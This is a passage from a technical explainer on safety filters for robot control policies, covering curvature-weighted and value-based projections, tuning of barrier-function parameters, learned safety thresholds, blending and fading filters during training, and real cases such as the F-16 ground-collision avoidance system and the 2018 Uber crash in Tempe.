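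The drawback is that Q can be hard to maximize. A neural network's Q can have several peaks, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, and a solver that climbs from the proposal may reach a lower one. Lin and Xu (2026) note in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that finding the highest peak can take too long for real-time control.

They approximate Q near the proposal instead. If the proposal is the action with the highest Q, the slope there is zero, and

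Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a_proposed) − ½(a − a_proposed)ᵀ W (a − a_proposed)

The matrix W contains the second derivatives of Q with their signs reversed. Maximising this approximation over the safe actions is the same as minimising a distance weighted by W, so the filter is still a projection. In the two-actuator example, W has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and the filter returns (0.1, 0.9).

If Q is exactly quadratic, the result is the best safe action. Otherwise, the return falls short of the best by at most

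L₂D³/(3μ³)

where L₂ is how fast the curvature changes from one action to another, D is now the largest weighted distance from the proposal to the actions under comparison, and μ² is the smallest curvature. The bound assumes that Q curves downwards by at least μ² throughout that region. A learned Q does not do this automatically, so Lin and Xu add terms to its training that favour strong, steady curvature.

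In the example, the ordinary projection lies at a weighted distance of 1.58 from the proposal. With D = 1.58 and μ = 1, the bound is 1.32L₂. The weighted correction is better by 0.8 when Q is quadratic, so it is guaranteed to stay better if L₂ is below about 0.6. If all the distances double, the advantage grows fourfold but the bound grows eightfold, so the guarantee no longer holds for large enough corrections.

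Lin and Xu tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to follow a path and avoid obstacles. Both the ordinary and the weighted projection avoided the obstacles, but the weighted one followed the path more closely near them, with similar computing time. This was only one task, and the simulation's barrier condition included a slack variable, so they did not test the weighted filter with a fully hard constraint.

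The approximation also relies on the policy proposing the action with the highest Q. A trained policy rarely does so exactly, and Q then has a slope at the proposal that the curvature leaves out. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026), in *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems*, include a slope. They first compute a function V̂ that estimates the task's future cost from each state if there were no constraints. During operation, their filter solves

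minimise ∇V̂ᵀgu + uᵀRu  
subject to hard barrier conditions and actuator limits

The first term is the rate at which the action changes the future cost, with g translating actions into motion as before. The second is the effort, weighted by R. Completing the square shows that this is another projection, which executes the safe action closest to

û = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V̂

with distances weighted by R. Unlike the Lyapunov program, it has no slack weight and no prescribed rate of progress. An engineer can change a constraint without recomputing V̂. But the proposal û comes from V̂ itself, so the method replaces the learned policy instead of correcting it.

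A simulated hovercraft using the method moved along a line to a goal 10 m away, with its speed limited to 1 m/s and its thrust to 1 N. The total cost was about 398.34, within 0.001 of the constrained optimum. In a second test, a spacecraft turned to a target orientation, and the filter came close to the optimum with limits on the momentum of the reaction wheels. It also did better than two Lyapunov-based controllers, both with those limits and with a pointing constraint.

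### Values that ignore later constraints

The hovercraft is a favourable case because its limits slow it down without changing its route. Suppose instead that one safe action leads towards a doorway that the filter will later block. From there, the task would cost 5 without the filter but costs 15 with it. Another safe action leads to an open route that costs 8 either way. A filter that relies on unconstrained values chooses the doorway because it compares 5 with 8, although the open route actually costs less.

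Alipour Shahraki and Lessard acknowledge that their method can fall short when the best path requires anticipating a constraint. Lin and Xu's training procedure has the same limitation, because it estimates future returns by maximising over all actions, including unsafe ones. Gros and colleagues' Q includes the constraints and would assign the doorway its true cost, but it would probably need retraining if the constraints changed.

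| What the filter optimises | Task information it needs | Computation at each step | Includes later constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | None | Quadratic program | No |
| Q over safe actions (Gros and colleagues) | Q for all safe actions | Search that may have several peaks | Yes |
| Distance weighted by curvature (Lin and Xu) | Curvature of Q at the proposal | Projection, similar in cost to the ordinary one | No |
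| Slope of V̂ plus effort (Alipour Shahraki and Lessard) | Slope of V̂ | Quadratic program | No |

Alipour Shahraki and Lessard's filter is the one that hardly reduced total corrections in the drone comparison by Autenrieb and colleagues. But it is designed to reduce task cost, which the comparison did not measure.

Weighting can also make the stalls behind obstacles worse. In the earlier disc example with k = 5, the machine gets trapped at (4, 0). If the filter gives sideways corrections a weight of w and forward ones a weight of 1, a small displacement along the disc's edge grows at a rate of 4/w − 5. This rate is −1 with equal weights, so the machine slides back into the trap, but it is positive when w is below 0.8, which lets the machine escape. If the task penalizes sideways changes more than forward ones, a task-based filter sets w above 1, and the machine returns to the trap faster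 than it would with equal weights.

### Why a wrong objective is safer than a soft constraint

As with the multi-step and learned-cost filters described earlier, the safety proof for a hard filter uses only the constraint, because the cost function only selects among allowed actions. Errors in W therefore do not affect Lin and Xu's guarantee, and errors in V̂ do not affect Alipour Shahraki and Lessard's.

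Errors in the objective can still harm the task. If learning swapped the two weights in the example, the filter would execute (0.9, 0.1). The sum would still be 1, but the task loss would be 3.65, nearly three times that of the ordinary projection. Smaller errors matter much less. If the filter estimated the second weight as 5 instead of 9, the loss would rise only from 0.45 to 0.47, and any estimate above 1 would still give a lower loss than the ordinary projection.

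The formal bound is far more pessimistic. For a learned Q, Lin and Xu add the term

G√(2ρ)D/μ²

where ρ is the largest possible error in W and G is the steepest slope of Q. In the example, an error of just 0.01 adds about 1.06, more than the whole advantage of 0.8. The bound therefore can't certify an improvement here, even though the improvement would be almost unchanged.

A soft safety constraint lets the filter execute actions outside the allowed set. If the penalty is squared, larger proposed actions exceed the limit by more. With a penalty weight of λ = 10 and a limit of 0.3, the executed action exceeds the limit by 0.06 when the policy proposes 1 and by 0.88 when it proposes 10. Safety therefore depends on the policy, whereas a hard filter is safe under any policy.

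Part of the guarantee still holds if the slack has a known upper bound, which a slack weight alone doesn't provide. If a machine starts in the safe set and dh/dt never falls below −αh by more than σ, then h never falls below −σ/α. With α = 2 per second and σ = 0.1 m/s, the machine overshoots the boundary by at most 5 cm, and an engineer can allow for that by moving the barrier 5 cm inwards.

A hard constraint protects the machine only if the solver returns an allowed action in time, which is harder when the objective is complicated, such as a neural network Q-function. Autenrieb and colleagues' implementation therefore keeps the ordinary barrier filter's action as a candidate while it searches for a better one.

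## How can a filter be kept from taking over from the policy?

A filter has taken over when its corrections determine what the machine does more than the policy's proposals do. Researchers measure this by the share of control steps that the filter corrects, the size of the corrections, and how much of the unfiltered policy's return the machine keeps.

Each measure can mislead. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone filter planned ten steps ahead, it corrected more than twice as many steps, yet the drone flew more smoothly. Definitions also differ between papers. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a robot comes within 0.45 m of an obstacle, regardless of how much the filter then changes. The size of a correction is also a poor guide to its effect on the task, as explained earlier.

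The share of return kept under the filter is closer to what operators care about, but the unfiltered policy may have earned its return by breaking the constraints. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle whose shortest route to its goal crossed a forbidden area. Its average return was 46.38 without a filter and 7.08 with one, so it kept only 15%, but fewer than 2% of the unfiltered runs were safe. It would be fairer to compare the filtered return with that of the best safe policy, which a perfect filter can match according to the separation theorem, but engineers seldom know that policy's return.

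### How α sets the balance

In a barrier filter, a single parameter can decide how much the policy controls. The car from the first section is 6 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, with maximum braking of 2 m/s². Its spare distance h is 2 m, and the limit on its acceleration is

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1) = α − 2

If α is raised from 1 to 4 per second, the filter lets the car accelerate at up to 2 m/s² instead of forcing it to brake at 1 m/s².

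| α (per second) | Limit on acceleration at 6 m | Executed action if the policy proposes +1 m/s² | Distance at which a car holding 4 m/s must start to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 8 m |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 m |
| 3 | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | 5.3 m |
| 4 | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² | 5 m |

The car needs 4 m to stop from this speed. As α grows, the last column approaches 4 m and the filter approaches a least-restrictive one.

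A large α leaves little room for error. Suppose the filter updates every half second, α is 4, and the policy proposes the full 2 m/s². By the next update, the car is 3.75 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, so it needs 6.25 m to stop. With α = 2, the car would have held its speed and been 4 m from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance.

If Δt is the time between updates, αΔt is roughly the fraction of h that the machine may use up before the filter acts again. Yang and colleagues prove a safety bound for a machine whose action sets its velocity, which requires αΔt to be at most 1. Their humanoid simulation updates every 0.005 seconds, so α can be as high as 200. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the fraction as the tuning parameter. At 1, the filter only checks that the next state is in the safe set, and near 0 it intervenes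 early and gently.

With fast updates, errors in the model are probably the greater danger. Suppose worn brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, and the policy tries to hold 4 m/s. The car then needs 5 m to stop. With α = 4, the filter starts braking 5 m from the wall, but only gently at first, so the car hits the wall. With α = 1, it starts braking at 8 m and never requires more than about 1.5 m/s², which the worn brakes can deliver.

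A barrier function that overestimates what the actuators can do has the same weakness from the start. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) explains that, with such a function, a steep α allows a fast approach but may require a stop that the machine cannot make. A shallow α makes the condition easier to meet, but it may keep the robot from moving near obstacles even when it could do so safely. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid tests showed this trade-off: α = 1 gave a higher return than α = 0.1 but also more failures.

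The filter can also adjust α as it runs. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) reviews methods that do this, some with reinforcement learning, and finds that they can substantially improve performance. It argues, however, that a network which outputs α directly does not guarantee that the machine can keep meeting the barrier condition within its actuator limits. Its own method predicts how safe and effective each candidate value would be before choosing one. As an earlier section explained, adjusting α does not free a machine that has stalled against an obstacle.

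### Thresholds in learned filters

A filter also intervenes less if it identifies more states as safe. Yun and colleagues' vehicle followed its path more closely after a learned backup policy enlarged the set of states certified as safe. When a filter estimates safety with a neural network, the engineer can change how many states it accepts as safe by moving a threshold.

Sue and colleagues' filter is one of these. It trains a safety critic by ordinary Q-learning on a reward that has nothing to do with the task. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, with more for being further from danger, and entering the unsafe region at step t costs

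1/(γᵗ(1 − γ))

The factor γᵗ keeps discounting from shrinking the penalty for a distant crash. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed penalty of 100, a crash 100 steps away counts as only −37, while the safe steps before it can earn up to 63, so a state from which a crash is unavoidable could have a positive value. With the factor included, the crash counts as −100 from the start of the run, and the total is negative.

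If the critic is exact, every state in the safe set has a positive value and every state outside it has a negative value. The filter then allows any proposed action whose value is above zero and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. A learned critic is never exact, so the engineer raises the threshold until the violations stop. For the vehicle with the forbidden area, a parameter search produced a threshold of 67.38.

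| Method | Average return | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Task policy with filter | 7.08 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.84 | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | −2.10 | 100% |

The filtered policy had the highest return of the three methods that were always safe. The filter also kept two other learned policies and a random one safe in every run, and a third learned policy safe in 98.8% of runs, although it had not been trained with any of them. As Sue and colleagues raised the threshold, safety improved and the return fell.

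On hardware, an inaccurate simulator made the filter much more restrictive. The team used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats wires inside it. The filter had to keep the bend below 30 degrees, but the simulator used to train it was typically off by about 15 degrees. The real limb stayed within its limit only with a threshold of 90, which the team describes as very conservative. They also warn that training the filter independently of the task may cause deadlocks when the two objectives conflict strongly.

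Engineers can set such a threshold from data instead of by trial and error. *AnySafe* (2025) derives it from a calibration dataset and a chosen level of caution. The filter was tested at two levels of caution on a robot that tried to sweep objects towards a forbidden area. It kept the objects out at both levels, but at the more cautious one it intervened earlier and left a wider margin.

### Handing over gradually

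An earlier section introduced Cao and colleagues' blend of the proposed and safe actions as a response to chattering. How much control the policy keeps depends on the shape of the safe action's weight λ, which they define as

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(eᵖ − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at its edge, and p sets how late the filter takes over.

| Safety margin m | λ with p = 1 | λ with p = 5 | λ with p = 10 |
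|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cao and colleagues train p together with the policy, so p rises where waiting longer earns more reward. The random variation in the policy's actions shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, so the machine explores less near the edge. If a monitor detects an imminent violation, λ jumps to 1 and the machine executes only the safe action.

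They compared this with a filter that switches to the same fallback, training each five times on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Switching: return | Switching: violations | Blending: return | Blending: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1880.5 | 0.2 | 2015.2 | 0 |

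On the cart and pole, the blended policy scored almost the same as an unfiltered one (478.6). Blending's advantage over switching was by far the largest on the quadrotor. Switching did slightly better on insulin dosing, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between training runs.

A further experiment deliberately made the two objectives conflict. The fallback always drove the cart towards position 0, while the task target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m away. With switching and a target 0.1 or 0.2 m away, the share of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors grew rapidly. With blending, the average λ kept falling for all three targets. The learned p was higher for more distant targets, so the policy gained more control where the fallback was less useful. On a real cart and pole, λ fell during training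 in the same way.

The override at the edge is essential. AdaLam, an earlier blending method in the comparison, adjusts its weight for task performance alone and has no override. On the quadrotor it averaged about 47,000 violations, though the number varied greatly between runs. Cao and colleagues' method needs a fallback policy and a safety monitor, both of which engineers must derive from a model of the machine. If that model is inaccurate or too cautious, the blended policy may explore less and perform worse.

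### Fading the filter out during training

Guerrier and colleagues reduce the filter's influence over time instead of over distance. Their simulated robot drives at 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m across, and the policy steers it towards a goal past one obstacle. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting the obstacle. A collision does not end the run, so a robot that stays inside the obstacle keeps losing points.

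They trained four versions with ten random seeds each. The plain version used soft actor-critic alone. The filter version let a barrier filter override the policy near the obstacle. The reward version penalised the policy for differing from the filter's action but never overrode it. The decay version executed a weighted average of the two actions near the obstacle, and the filter's weight fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

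| Version | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Rarely reaches the goal | Does not reliably avoid the obstacle |
| Filter | Reaches the goal | Drives through the obstacle |
| Reward | Does not learn the task | Does not learn the task |
| Decay | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal and avoids the obstacle |

The filter version failed without the filter because its critic assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. The filter had kept the robot out of the obstacle during training, so the critic had no experience of what happens there. The decay version's critic looked almost identical early in training but later assigned negative values inside the obstacle. By then the robot hardly ever came close enough to activate the filter, and it could also drive out of the obstacle after a collision. A real four-wheeled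 robot followed paths similar to those of the simulated one.

The decay version has to collide to learn this, because its protection weakens before it has learned to avoid the obstacle. Collisions are acceptable in simulation, but preventing them is one of the main reasons to use a filter on hardware. The evidence is also limited to a single obstacle in a small arena.

The failure of the reward version probably does not generalise. On Yang and colleagues' navigation task, a policy trained with a safety reward and no filter reached its goal in 91.9% of runs. Yang and colleagues also rewarded the robot for any progress towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only arrival and let the penalties accumulate, which would make the goal much harder to discover.

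### Teaching the policy the filter's rule

Yang and colleagues want the policy to follow the barrier condition by itself, so that the robot can run without a filter. During training, they filter every action and subtract two penalties from the reward. One is for how far the policy's proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and the other is for how far that action is from the filtered one.

When tested without a filter, policies trained with penalties alone (91.9%) did almost as well as those trained with both penalties and a filter (92.7%). The gap was larger when the robot's motion was disturbed at random, with 87.6% for penalties alone and 91.7% for both. Filtering also prevents violations during training and speeds up learning.

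The team then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high without a sensor to detect them, but it caught its feet and stumbled when its policy had been trained without the barrier terms. These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rate for the real robot.

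Sun and colleagues had already trained policies on their imaginary cost in 2023. They proved that if a policy never triggers the filter during a run, the run would be the same without the filter, and therefore still safe. In their simulations, the number of triggers per step fell close to zero, and so did violations in tests without the filter.

However, a trigger rate close to zero is a weaker guarantee than a rate of zero. If a policy triggers the filter once in 10,000 steps, and the triggers are independent, about 10% of 1,000-step runs contain at least one. Without the filter, the machine executes an unsafe action in those runs and may enter states that it never visited in training. Sun and colleagues state that their equivalence result requires the condition to hold on every run, and they leave the case where it holds only on average to future work. The proof also assumes a perfect model.

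Removing the filter saves computation and avoids corrections based on faulty measurements. Yang and colleagues cite noisy estimates of the robot's state as a reason to run a humanoid without one. But the filter's guarantee covers every policy, and without it the evidence for safety is a record of test runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 fails, an engineer would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure. In Yang and colleagues' 1,000 simulated tests, the policy trained with both ingredients failed in 73 runs without the filter and 10 with it.

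The drone study found that a policy trained with a heavy correction penalty can earn almost the same return when the filter is removed, although it still broke constraints. For most machines, it therefore makes sense to train the policy to comply and still keep the filter. A policy that rarely needs correction loses little performance to the filter, which still catches its mistakes.

### Policies that nobody can retrain

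All of these training methods require a policy that the team can change. Many robots now run policies trained to imitate recorded human demonstrations, and retraining these policies with a filter would require new data or a simulator. Diffusion policies, a common type, start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions.

People normally record demonstrations without a safety filter. When a barrier filter pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid a person, the arm can end up in positions that no demonstration contains. The policy's output is unreliable in those positions, so a small, safe correction can cause the rest of the task to fail.

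Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keep the arm on the policy's path and change only its speed. Their filter works as follows:

1. It turns the policy's sequence of actions into a smooth trajectory.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, it computes every position a nearby person could reach, given limits on human speed and acceleration.
3. It checks whether the arm could move a little further and still brake to a stop along the path in time.
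4. If so, the arm continues. If not, it executes the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

In the hardware tests, the policy received camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a slow or stationary arm did not produce inputs unlike its training data.

In one test, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with this filter and 43% with a barrier filter. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77%, but every run broke the safety rule. Römer and colleagues plotted the arm's paths and found that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations.

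They also ran three simulated tasks, with 100 runs each and a moving ball in place of the person.

| Task | Planned trajectory, no filter | Barrier filter | Path-consistent braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 92% | 11% | 97% |
| Move a can | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 34% | 0% | 30% |

Planning the trajectory lowered the success rate, while braking hardly affected it. Success on the nut task fell from 74% of runs, with the robot's usual controller and no filter, to 34%. Römer and colleagues think that small errors in converting hand positions to joint angles caused most of this drop. An engineer who compared only the filtered system with the original would have blamed the filter.

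The method suits settings where people and objects move out of the arm's way. If something stationary blocks the path, the arm may wait indefinitely, and the paper leaves such obstacles to future work. The method also requires that standing still be safe, which is true for an arm on a table but not for an aircraft.

### Two systems outside the laboratory

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter carries a filter that takes control to prevent crashes into the ground. It filters a human pilot, not a learned policy, but its designers faced the same question of when to intervene. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, list three requirements in order of priority:

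1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If two of these conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. The system therefore becomes inactive when preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. A hard safety filter does the reverse, putting the constraint above everything else.

The ranking reflects experience with earlier warning systems. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to react, so those systems produced many unnecessary alarms, and pilots learned to ignore them. The automatic system can wait until the pilot no longer has time to avoid the ground. It continuously predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a 5 g climb, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path touches the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre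 and then quickly returns control to the pilot.

The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction*, which describes the same three requirements, explains that pilots switch off any system that keeps interfering, so it no longer protects them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The argument about pilots does not carry over directly to a learned policy, which can't switch off its filter, but the engineers who build the machine can switch it off.

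In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a computer was driving. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a filter on Uber's driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the Volvo system was off whenever the computer drove. Uber and Volvo told the US investigators that this was partly because the radars of both systems used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals. The other reason they gave was that the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. A filter placed between the policy and the machine avoids this second problem, because only the filter's output reaches the brakes.

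Uber's own software also suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber did this because it was concerned about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable within the software's braking limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. In Tempe, it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but the emergency only 1.2 seconds before, so the suppression ended with 0.2 seconds left.

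Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's emergency braking operate while the computer was driving, and changed its own software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact.
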